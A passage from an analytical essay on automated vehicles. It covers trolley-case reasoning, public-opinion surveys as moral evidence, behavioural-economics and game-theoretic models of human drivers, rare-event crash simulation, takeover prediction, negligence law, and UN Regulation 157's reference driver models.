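Keeling also discusses what he calls the Impossible Deliberation Argument. Trolley cases seem to suit software that follows explicit rules, whereas automated vehicles rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no such rules. Keeling accepts that this argument rules out one use of trolley cases, such as Derek Leben's proposal that a car should compare everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then pick the one that gives the worst-off person the best chance. A real car wouldn't know those chances, or even know for certain how many people were involved.

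For other uses, Keeling distinguishes a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that does the most good, and still advise people to be kind and grateful instead of calculating. Similarly, philosophers can explain what makes a car's action right and leave engineers to find software that tends to act that way. This division of labour is reasonable, but somebody still has to turn the criterion into numbers. Roff points out that a learning system needs hundreds or thousands of practice runs in which someone has already specified what counts as a good result.

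Trolley cases supply only some of those numbers. Keeling argues that they help settle how bad each outcome is, and that a designer can add the probabilities afterwards. Nyholm and Smids think reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Their truck example shows that each side is partly right. Suppose the truck will certainly kill all five passengers unless the car swerves, and a designer counts killing the pedestrian as k times as bad as letting one passenger die. If she would not have the car swerve when swerving was certain to kill him, k is more than 5. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would swerve if the risk to him were only 1 per cent. If the designer agrees, 0.01k is less than 5, so k is less than 500.

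Designers need both the trolley case, which gives a lower limit, and the question about risk, which gives an upper one. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify killing the pedestrian has no upper limit, and on this way of counting would have to refuse even the smallest risk to him. That would rule out ordinary driving too.

### What public opinion could be evidence of

Designers who want to use people's considered judgements need to know what those judgements are evidence of. One answer is that they are evidence of moral truth. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) criticises a common form of this idea, in which researchers use dilemmas as a benchmark, or a set of scored test questions. Software that agrees with the Moral Machine's majority would score well, but the score would measure agreement with average opinion, not how ethical the software is. LaCroix calls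 using dilemmas as a benchmark a category mistake, because dilemmas are designed to have no clear solution. Philosophers use them to find out which details change people's intuitions, and then try to explain why.

Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this, but says that researchers often present data about opinions as if they were facts about ethics. His objection is weaker for cases that aren't dilemmas. A car that hits a child when the next lane is empty has failed by any standard, so a benchmark of such cases would be useful, though it would mostly test competence.

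Surveying more people makes the results more precise, but it doesn't show which question a designer should have asked. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But people who answer the same survey share its wording, so their judgements may not be independent. In Bigman and Gray's survey, most people saved women over men when they had to choose, but nearly everyone who could choose equal treatment did so.

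Opinion is better evidence of what people will accept. Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens disagreed with them and refused to use the cars. Nyholm uses an episode from 2016 to show that it matters which citizens a company listens to. Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's automated cars would put their occupants first, which is what many survey respondents want from a car they would buy. After a public outcry, he said that the press had taken his remarks out of context. Buyers and other road users may accept different rules, and neither group's acceptance makes a rule right.

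A third possibility is that public opinion makes a rule legitimate. Himmelreich thinks people disagree too much about morality for any moral theory to settle the matter, so society needs a political compromise. On this view, people should have a say in rules that could kill them, even if they are wrong about ethics. Keeling replies that a rule needs more than broad acceptance, because its immorality would be a reason to reject it even if the public favoured it. He adds that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and are widely accepted.

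John Harris's *The Immoral Machine* (2020), which Nyholm summarises, denies that a survey can provide legitimacy of this kind. Harris argues that decisions about life and death should come from slow, careful moral and legal deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoons. His argument applies at least as strongly to choices made within a second in a virtual car, but not to citizens who hear evidence and argue for several weekends. Harris also objects to cars that "target" some people over others, as if condemning them to death. Deliberation can't answer that objection, because a careful assembly could still vote for targeting. A rule that the car brakes in its lane comes closer to meeting it, because the car doesn't select anyone.

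### Filtering public preferences through theory

Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a way to use survey data in public policy without simply following them. As Hölzer describes it, their method, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, builds on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Savulescu and his co-authors first "launder" the survey data by removing preferences that reflect bias or bad method, then compare the rest with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. A policy has more support the better it fits both.

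Hurried choices would be obvious ones to exclude. Beyond that, the result depends on the details. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair apply the method to age in a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews. The Moral Machine's visitors strongly favoured the young, but 61.1 per cent of people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies wanted a car to ignore age. Moral theories conflict too, because a Kantian would forbid any distinction by personal features and a utilitarian would tend to favour people with more years to live. Paulo and Kirchmair resolve the conflict by appealing to human rights, which include a right to equality, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

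But the tie arose only because of the question they relied on. When Paulo and his colleagues offered a specific impartial rule, such as choosing at random, only 41.2 per cent chose it for decisions involving age. On that figure, public opinion would favour the young, and appealing to human rights would mean overruling the public instead of breaking a tie. Hölzer also doubts that human rights add a separate reason, since moral theories already include objections to discrimination. He notes too that the method doesn't specify how to balance public opinion against moral theory.

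Hölzer also disputes how Paulo and Kirchmair report Bigman and Gray's study. They write that 81.6 per cent of people still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment, and that 17.9 per cent chose equality. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary data appear to show the reverse. If he is right, the two figures were swapped, an error that no filter can correct, and the preference for saving more lives, which has looked like the most stable one, has an important exception. Studies using sliders and virtual cars still support that preference. The wording may also explain some of the difference, because a person who counts every life equally could choose "equal treatment" and still want a car to save five people instead of one.

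### Ordinary traffic and professional ethicists

Savulescu and others have called on designers to combine ordinary people's intuitions with the judgement of experts. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied both groups, using everyday traffic instead of deadly crashes. In one scenario, a parent who is either caring or abusive is rushing a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

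In the first study, 457 professional ethicists rated such behaviour from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). About half read descriptions and the rest watched computer-generated videos. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating:

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying a traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
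| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no significant difference to how they weighed these features. Cecchini and colleagues take this to suggest that designers could build on shared judgements even though ethicists disagree about theory. But a failure to find a difference is only weak evidence of agreement. The scenarios were also unlikely to reveal theoretical disagreements, because they involved problems such as a child missing school. Utilitarians and their opponents disagree about cases such as killing one person to save five.

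The effect of the format is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on considered judgements. The participants were trained ethicists judging without the time pressure of a crash, yet those who read the scenarios rated breaking a traffic rule as more acceptable than obeying it, and those who watched the videos did the opposite. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that made the violation seem reasonable, but they can't confirm this from their data.

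Only the driver's character clearly affected the ratings in the same direction in both formats. It also had a strong effect in the second study, where 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. A car has no character in the ordinary sense, but Cecchini and colleagues think that its driving style, such as how sharply it accelerates and brakes, could influence people similarly. Both studies showed human drivers, so we don't yet know whether people would judge a car this way.

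## How do models from behavioural economics help a car predict people?

An automated vehicle has to predict what people will do as well as decide how to treat them. Before it turns left across oncoming traffic, for example, it needs to estimate whether the approaching driver will slow down. Engineers could use one model of a human driver for both jobs, but the model's accuracy in predicting drivers wouldn't justify having the car imitate them. If most drivers speed up at a yellow light, a car waiting to turn should let them pass, but it doesn't follow that the car should speed up at yellow lights too.

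Prediction also avoids some of the trouble with inferring values. A car that needs only the probability of each action can ignore whether people act on their values or by mistake, as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the difference matters. A driver who cuts in closely because she misjudges distances will probably do it more often in fog, while one who cuts in because she is late may do it less.

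### Prospect theory at a yellow light

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes how people choose between gambles when they know the outcomes and the probabilities. It departs from expected utility theory in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and they give each outcome a weight that differs from its probability. The value of a gain or loss x is

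v(x) = x<sup>α</sup> for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)<sup>β</sup> for losses

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and β at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 for a typical participant. Losing $100 then counts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100, but losing $200 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing $100. The weight of a loss with probability p is

w(p) = p<sup>δ</sup>/(p<sup>δ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>δ</sup>)<sup>1/δ</sup>

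where δ was 0.69 in the same study. (The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, applies the weights to the chance of doing at least that badly, which makes no difference when only one loss is possible.)

| Probability of a loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

The driver therefore gives a 5 per cent chance of a crash about as much weight in her choice as an 11 per cent chance should have. She may do this even when she knows that the chance is 5 per cent.

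Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used the theory to predict whether a driver would stop at a yellow light. She is returning a rental car, and an automated vehicle facing her is waiting to turn left. She will pay a $500 fine if she speeds up and the light turns red, or a late-return penalty if she stops.

Suppose the penalty for being late is $30, and if a driver speeds up, there is a 5 per cent chance that the light turns red and she is fined $500. The expected fine is $25, so a driver who minimises expected costs speeds up. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, a driver stops whenever the late penalty is below about $41, so she would stop here. Loss aversion makes no difference, because both options involve only losses. When the light has a 95 per cent chance of turning red, the bias reverses, and she speeds up once the late penalty exceeds about $416, even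 though the expected fine is $475.

Kwon and colleagues gave 30 Americans such choices online, sometimes with an 8-second limit. Between 55 and 80 per cent chose to stop in each version, even when the light would rarely turn red and stopping was the worse choice on average. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on the research, the noisy-rational model cannot make a worse option more likely than a better one, whatever the value of b. The prospect-theory model fitted the choices much better than the noisy-rational model when a red light was unlikely, and equally well when it was likely.

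This comparison is weaker than it looks. The prospect-theory model has six adjustable parameters and the noisy-rational model has one, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have scored both models on the same choices they used to fit them. Their significance test also appears to count 30 random draws of the fitted parameters as separate observations in each version of the question. Taking more draws would make almost any difference significant, even if the number of drivers stayed the same.

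A smaller experiment in their appendix is more convincing. Seventeen people played two maze games with uncertain rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to one maze and tested it on the other, and the prospect-theory model predicted the new moves better. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. People who give too much weight to small probabilities would choose this way.

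It is less clear how much the better model would help a car at a junction. Kwon and colleagues motivate it with the example of a driver who tries to beat the light while the car, expecting her to stop, turns in front of her. But their respondents were too cautious, so a car that used the noisy-rational model would mostly have waited for people who were going to stop. Waiting would still have been the right decision. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a few seconds' delay, the car should turn only when the chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000. It should therefore wait whether 30 or 50 per cent of drivers speed up, and it needs a model that is accurate when the prediction is nearly certain.

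Better average predictions help more when mistakes do little harm. In another of their experiments, ten people each stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. People built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. A robot that predicted this got in their way less, and the pairs finished sooner.

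### Risks that people learn from experience

Prospect theory was developed mainly from choices in which people read the probabilities. When people learn the probabilities by choosing repeatedly and seeing what happens, they often act as if they gave rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

Part of the explanation is that small samples often contain no rare events at all. Suppose a driver judges a junction by the last ten times she sped up at its yellow light. If the light turns red 5 per cent of the time, the chance that she never got caught is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60 per cent, and in that case she sees no risk. If she got caught once, she puts the risk at 10 per cent, which is twice the true figure. With the $500 fine and the invented $30 penalty, three drivers facing the same light would act differently:

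| How the driver judges the risk | What she does |
|---|---|
| Minimises her expected costs | speeds up |
| Reads that the risk is 5%, and weights it as in prospect theory | stops |
| Goes by her last ten attempts | speeds up 60% of the time |

People may also rely too heavily on recent experience. After a near miss, a driver may be careful for a day or two and then return to her old habits. People differ in how far back they look, so a car can't assume that everyone underweights rare events equally.

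In one version of their question, meant to imitate experience, Kwon and colleagues told people that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that sped up. This is still a description, because people get the whole record at once and can't miss the 19. Real drivers have met hundreds of yellow lights and seldom suffered for speeding up. If they learn as people do in the experiments on experience, a car that relied on the 1992 figures would overestimate their caution, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

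The evidence is mixed on whether drivers think too little or too much about the risk of a crash, as opposed to a fine. Most drivers have never had a serious collision, so experience alone would lead them to ignore the possibility. But Lieder and colleagues' theory, in which extreme outcomes come to mind first, implies that a driver who has heard about such a crash may think of it far too often. A survey can't show which influence is stronger, but recordings of the same drivers at the same junctions over several months might, if some of them had a near miss during that time.

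### Two drivers who must guess what the other will do

The driver at the yellow light faces a signal that doesn't react to her, but when two drivers meet at a crossing, each has to guess what the other will do. Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither driver could do better by changing only her own behaviour. This assumes that both always choose their best reply. In a quantal response equilibrium, they follow the logistic rule instead, so better moves are likelier but not certain, and each driver allows for the other's mistakes. *EvoQRE* (2026) applies this idea to simulated traffic for testing automated vehicles, on the grounds that drivers' departures from perfect rationality are structured rather than mere errors.

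Suppose two drivers reach an unmarked crossing together. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, both lose 10. If the other driver goes with probability p, going is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. When both behave alike, p must therefore satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(1 − 11p)))

| Reliability b | Chance that each driver goes | Chance that both go |
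|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.6% |
| unlimited (Nash) | 9% | 0.8% |

If b were really 1, an engineer who assumed perfect rationality would expect less than a fifth of the collisions that occur. The game also has equilibria in which one driver usually goes and the other usually waits, as when both know who has priority.

Level-k models instead limit how many steps people take in reasoning about each other. A level-0 driver doesn't think about the other driver at all and, in a common version, picks a move at random. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. At the crossing, a level-1 driver expects the other to go half the time, and so waits. A level-2 driver expects the other to wait, and so goes. Two level-2 drivers therefore collide, although each chose the best response to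 the driver she expected. A level-3 driver expects the other to go, and so waits. More sophisticated drivers are therefore not always safer for a car to meet, and if the car misjudges someone's level, it can predict the opposite of what that person does.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a quantal response model to recorded traffic. One driver turns left while an oncoming driver goes straight, and both care about safety, speed and traffic rules. A neural network simultaneously learns how much weight each driver gives these aims and how reliably the driver pursues them. In simulations, the model was more realistic than one based on Nash equilibrium.

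However, the model's drivers could not handle an emergency. The driver coming straight on chooses among five accelerations, and the hardest braking available is 2 m/s². At 50 km/h she would need 48 metres to stop, four times as far as under hard braking. This limit is reasonable for modelling ordinary turns, in which people rarely brake hard. But it makes the model unsuitable for predicting the second before a crash, because it excludes hard braking, the most common human response.

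### Simulating crashes that hardly ever happen

Models of imperfect drivers can also help engineers test a car before it meets real ones. Serious conflicts are so rare that most simulations of normal traffic would contain none. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, studied drivers who change lanes directly in front of an automated vehicle. They counted a run as a near-crash if the gap shrank to a centimetre or less while the automated vehicle was still moving. Near-crashes occurred in about 1 in 1,800 runs under normal simulated traffic. An engineer would need nearly 700,000 runs to estimate a rate that low to within 10 per cent.

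Importance sampling needs far fewer simulated runs. The engineer simulates dangerous drivers more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for it. If a certain kind of close, fast lane change is 50 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each near-crash it causes counts as a fiftieth of one. The estimate is right on average, and it varies less because many more runs end in a near-crash.

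Sarkar and Czarnecki used bounded rationality to decide which dangerous drivers to simulate. Their driver has three aims: to keep a safe distance, to leave enough time before a collision and to make progress. Each aim has its own b, which can be negative, unlike b in the ordinary logistic rule. When it is negative, the driver tends to choose what is worst for that aim. The signs of the three b values give eight types of driver, such as one who cuts in fast and close. A computer searches for the type that causes the most near-crashes, then for the most dangerous driver of that type.

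With this method, 3 to 4 per cent of runs ended in a near-crash. The rate was about the same with the standard method, which searches for dangerous conditions without modelling behaviour, though the paper's text and its averages are inconsistent about which rate was higher. Sarkar and Czarnecki report that their estimates varied far less and took a third less effort, and that an engineer can see what kind of driving caused the trouble, which helps when fixing the car.

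A negative b is hard to interpret as bounded rationality, because a driver with limited time and attention would miss a safe gap by accident, not seek out an unsafe one. This hardly matters for testing, since the simulation only has to produce the dangerous lane changes somehow. The correction matters much more, because to count a near-crash as a fiftieth of one, the engineer must know how often real drivers change lanes like that, and Sarkar and Czarnecki note that driving data contain mostly typical behaviour.

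They fitted a version of their model to four-fifths of 74,449 recorded lane changes. Its distribution of gaps closely matched that of the remaining fifth, with a correlation of 0.98. But this figure compares two sorted lists, which nearly always correlate strongly, and it depends mostly on ordinary lane changes. The model could fit this well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the closest one in 10,000 lane changes. The estimated crash rate would then be wrong by a similar factor, however many simulations the engineer ran.

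### How far ahead a car should plan

An automated vehicle that uses a model of a human driver must also decide how far ahead to rely on its predictions. *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) studies this mathematically for one automated vehicle and one human driver, who plans only a few steps ahead and often chooses imperfectly. The vehicle predicts the driver's next L actions, plans its own around them, and uses a rough estimate of how good its position will be after that.

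The rough estimate matters less when the vehicle looks further ahead, because the vehicle discounts the distant future. But every wrong prediction also shifts the predicted positions of both cars, and these errors add up. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the vehicle loses compared with perfect planning. As the look-ahead length L increases, this limit first falls and then rises, so beyond some point planning further ahead makes the guarantee worse. Because the vehicle plans around a predicted driver instead of the real one, they relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a stand-in for a goal too hard can damage the goal itself.

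Their formula also implies that consistent prediction errors are much worse than random ones. After l steps, the contribution of random errors that average out to zero grows with √(l(l + 1)/2), which is about 7 after ten steps. If the vehicle always errs in the same direction, for example by expecting the driver to brake slightly harder than she does, the contribution grows with l(l + 1)/2, which is 55 after ten steps. This supports the case for modelling people's biases instead of treating all their mistakes as noise. A car that overestimated drivers' caution at yellow lights would make this kind of consistent error.

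The result gives only a limit on the loss, and Wang and colleagues tested it on numerical examples, without real drivers. An engineer can't use it to choose between planning two seconds ahead and six. It does suggest that the right choice depends on the driver, and that a car should plan less far ahead around someone whose behaviour it predicts badly.

### Handing control to someone who isn't ready

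Sometimes the person a car has to predict is its own driver. Many automated vehicles drive themselves only under certain conditions and alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. The driver may have been watching a film, and may have only a few seconds to look up, work out what is happening and start steering. If the car could predict early that the driver was about to crash, it could give a warning or brake.

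*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates a driver's limits as she takes over. The study's 41 participants, aged 20 to 35, sat in a simulator with a real car's cockpit. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. It asked them to take over when roadworks in their lane were 4 to 10 seconds away. Each person did this 32 times. Judging by the reported figures, about 350 of the 1,312 takeovers, more than one in four, ended in a collision.

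The model is a simulated driver that learned to drive by trial and error and has three limits. It perceives distances imprecisely, particularly far away, it reacts strongly to anything that looms in front of it, and its steering and pedal responses are delayed by up to two seconds. Unlike the accumulation models of braking, it produces continuous steering and pedal movements.

To estimate a real driver's limits, the system keeps 20 guesses about them. Ten times a second, it simulates what a driver with each set of limits would have done over the past half-second and gives more weight to the guesses that match what she did. It uses the weighted average to predict the next three seconds. Sun and colleagues tested it on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision:

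| Method | Warned at least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the driver's limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Assumes a driver without limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assumes constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

An extra second is valuable, since a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. But every takeover in the test ended in a collision, so a system that sounded the alarm constantly would have scored 100 per cent. Suppose 1 takeover in 1,000 on real roads leads to a crash, and the system also gives a warning in 10 per cent of the safe ones. More than 99 per cent of its warnings would then be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Sun and colleagues also recorded over 900 takeovers without a collision, which they could use to measure the rate of false alarms.

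The comparison also doesn't show which part of the system helped, because the driver model without limits lacks the constant updating too. A model with fixed, average limits might have done nearly as well, and a carmaker could build it more easily.

Sun and colleagues checked their estimates against eye-tracking. On average, more than three-quarters of the periods in which the system inferred that a driver was seeing poorly overlapped with periods of abnormal gaze. But their definition of abnormal gaze was broad. One criterion alone covers 35 per cent of the recording by construction, and any overlap, however brief, counts as a match, so many periods would have matched by chance. Without an estimate of how many, the eye-tracking is only weak evidence that the system measures what is going on in the driver's mind.

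The type of hazard may matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates* by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), 38 people took over driving from a simulated car when either a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before taking over, they had been doing nothing, having a conversation or doing a memory task. Takeovers, measured from the driver's first movement until she had passed the hazard or stopped, lasted 15.1 seconds on average for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed vehicle. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian.

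Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed the duration significantly. The estimates exclude effects larger than about three seconds, but even a one-second delay could decide whether someone crashes. Timing also started only once the driver had begun to act, so these figures would not show whether distraction slowed the driver's reaction. Strangely, people rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than takeovers after doing nothing, perhaps because the task kept them alert.

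Some of the difference between the hazards comes from the road rather than the driver, because passing a person standing in the road takes longer than changing lanes around a wreck. Even so, the difference is a problem for any system tuned to one situation. Sun and colleagues tested only roadworks on a motorway, and limits that explain how a driver changes lanes there may not predict how the same driver brakes for a pedestrian.

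### From ordinary traffic to emergencies

The numbers in most of these models come from surveys, routine driving or simulators, because there are few recordings of real emergencies. Whether they still hold in a crash depends partly on what they represent. The time needed to move a foot from one pedal to another probably changes little. The reliability parameter b is more likely to change, because it also reflects time pressure.

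Some evidence suggests that b changes with the time available. Lian and colleagues describe an earlier model of lane changes in which drivers' choices become more reliable the longer they have to decide. It predicted 91.5 per cent of decisions in recorded motorway traffic. If the pattern is real, a value of b measured in people who had several seconds to decide is too high for someone who has one second. An engineer could extend the fitted curve down to one second, but ordinary traffic would have provided no data for that part of it.

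Schumann and colleagues' active-inference model of a driver predicted collisions at a junction using parameter values chosen for other situations. This is good evidence that a model with realistic limits can carry over from one emergency to another. It doesn't show that data from ordinary driving is enough to predict behaviour in emergencies, because the parameter values came from emergencies.

To test this directly, researchers could record each person in routine simulated traffic for an hour, estimate her limits, and then surprise her once with an oncoming car. They would compare how well her reaction is predicted by her own estimated limits and by the average limits of other people in the same emergency. If her own limits predict no better than the average, a car would gain little from observing its driver or nearby drivers in ordinary traffic. The experiment would need many participants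 because each would face only one emergency.

In the meantime, a car can plan for a range of drivers instead of only the most likely one. Suppose it has to turn across the path of someone approaching at 50 km/h. If it allows for a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, it needs a gap 14 metres longer, which adds about a second to its wait.

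## What standard must a car meet in an emergency?

Courts have long allowed for how little a person can do in a second. American negligence law requires a driver to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances, including the time available. N.C.P.I.'s *Negligence Issue—Doctrine of Sudden Emergency* (2022) sets out the sudden-emergency doctrine for juries in North Carolina. Under this doctrine, a driver who unexpectedly faces imminent danger doesn't have to show the judgement she would need with more time. She meets the legal standard if she decides as a reasonable and prudent person would in that moment, even if another choice looks safer in hindsight.

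Jurors applying this doctrine to the driver who steered away from the truck would ask whether steering was a reasonable choice for someone with one second to act. They would not hold it against her that braking turned out to be better. But the doctrine protects only people who did not help cause the emergency, so she couldn't rely on it if she had been speeding.

*The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida* quotes a judge who tried to describe what happens in such a driver's mind. According to the judge, her movement is purposeful but "not on the plane of conscious deliberation". The article treats this psychology as unnecessary, because excitement and lack of time are enough to excuse a poor choice.

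Some judges think the doctrine adds nothing. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) described it as an aid to juries, not a departure from the usual standard. According to Casebriefs' *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services, Inc*, a later court called it "a generally useless appendage to the law of negligence", since a reasonable person's conduct already depends on the circumstances. These judges disagree about whether jurors need a separate instruction, but they would all take the lack of time into account.

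### Does the excuse pass to a manufacturer?

Gurney (2016), in *Crashing Into the Unknown*, thinks the doctrine might also protect an automated vehicle that makes a poor decision while avoiding someone else's mistake. He gives two limits. Some American states have abolished or restricted the doctrine, and it doesn't cover an emergency that the defendant caused. A manufacturer whose faulty brakes send a car towards a pram could not use it to defend the car's choice of what to hit.

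A more serious obstacle is that the doctrine is meant to excuse people who had no time to think. Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that programmers write a car's crash logic months or years ahead. A manufacturer could still ask for some allowance for the limits of the car's sensors or brakes, but hardly for a badly chosen rule.

Gurney expects most lawsuits over such rules to concern design defects. Most American courts would then ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. This test suits a decision made in advance, provided the court considers other emergencies as well as the crash that led to the lawsuit. Suppose one design leads to 40 deaths in 1,000 emergencies and another to 50, mostly in different crashes. The first design is safer, but some of its victims would have survived with the second,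 and their families could truthfully say so in court. Comparing designs across many emergencies requires expert witnesses, which Gurney warns is expensive.

The law can also discourage a manufacturer from designing software that intervenes to save lives. Suppose a human driver is about to kill five people, and the software could take over and hit a parked car instead. Gurney thinks the manufacturer would probably not be liable for the deaths if the software did nothing, but would be liable for damaging the parked car if it intervened. He adds that a court might treat the failure to intervene as a design defect, which would reduce this perverse incentive.

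### Computing what a car should have foreseen

Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose that software could work out whether a car should have prevented a crash. They start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

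To apply the formula, experts first build a library of traffic scenarios and agree on what a reasonable automated vehicle would do in each. The burden is the extra cost of that action compared with what the actual car planned. The software then estimates the likely injuries a few seconds before the crash and prices them with American accident statistics, which put a death at $1,869,000.

In the worked example, a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. The car is either speeding on a quiet residential street or driving below the limit on a busy highway.

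| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the car's actual plan | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of the reasonable response | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Expected loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | foreseeable | not foreseeable |

On the quiet street, the car should slow down even if the expected loss applies only when a child follows the ball, as long as this happens more than about once in 40 times. The highway result is less robust. The cost of the reasonable response there is exactly the value of one death plus 45,000, so the calculation seems to assume that braking hard will certainly kill a passenger when the next vehicle runs into the car. If the chance of that death were below 46 per cent, the cost would fall below the expected loss and the result would reverse.

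The word "foreseeable" is also misleading here. In Gurney's account, courts use Hand's formula to decide how much care someone owed, and foreseeability is a separate question about which harms the person is liable for. Anyone can foresee that a child might run onto a highway. The calculation shows at most that preventing the collision in the last two seconds would have been too great a burden. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that acting earlier would usually be less of a burden, so the result depends on how long before the collision the calculation begins.

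They also object to using human drivers as the standard. An automated vehicle can predict some movements better than a person, which may make it more culpable for a crash, but it may be worse at understanding a cyclist who tries to make eye contact. Regulators have still mostly chosen a human standard.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

A regulator can't wait for crash statistics to establish whether a new car is safe. Goodall cites a calculation that a car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 99 per cent confident that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers. A faster method is to simulate a dangerous situation and test whether a reference driver model, which is a computer model of a human driver, crashes. If the model avoids the crash, the automated vehicle should avoid it too.

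UN Regulation 157 uses this method for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. In the regulation's third annex, UNECE, the UN body responsible for it, offers two models of that driver as guidance. For a cut-in, they work like this:

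| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in when | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the two cars' positions and speeds indicate a risk |
| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 s | none |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking level | 0.774g (7.59 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | in proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |
| Brakes only if | a collision is less than 2 s away | either of two measures of risk is above zero |

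Neither model can steer. If a model crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable by that model's standard. The regulation notes that an automated vehicle may be able to prevent some of these crashes, but it sets the minimum by what a person could do. This partly restores the excuse that negligence law might deny a manufacturer, because the crashes its car has to avoid depend on human delays.

The two models can give different results. Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 108 km/h and a car in the next lane at 72 km/h, so the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres each second. The other car moves sideways at 1 m/s and is 18 metres ahead when its centre crosses the 0.375-metre limit.

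Model 1 starts braking 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds later, when 6.5 metres are left. While its braking builds up, the gap shrinks by 5.54 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.72 m/s. Losing the remaining speed takes another 7.72²/(2 × 7.59) = 3.93 metres. It therefore needs about 9.5 metres, about 3 more than it has.

| | Starts braking after | Gap left | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
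| Model 1 | 1.15 s | 6.5 m | 9.5 m | hits the car at a relative speed of 24 km/h |
| The same driver, half a second faster | 0.65 s | 11.5 m | 9.5 m | avoids it by 2 m |
| Model 2 | 0.38 s | 14.3 m | at most 14.1 m | just avoids it |

Model 2 starts braking earlier because it responds as soon as the other car begins to move sideways (assuming cars 4.5 metres long with 1.7 metres between their sides). It avoids a collision even with gentle braking at 4 m/s². The cut-in is therefore preventable under Model 2 but not under the other model.

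### Do these models drive like careful people?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins, all near-crashes in which the driver braked in time. The cut-ins came from the same American recordings of everyday driving that supplied most of the data on rear-end crashes. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed each one on a computer and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

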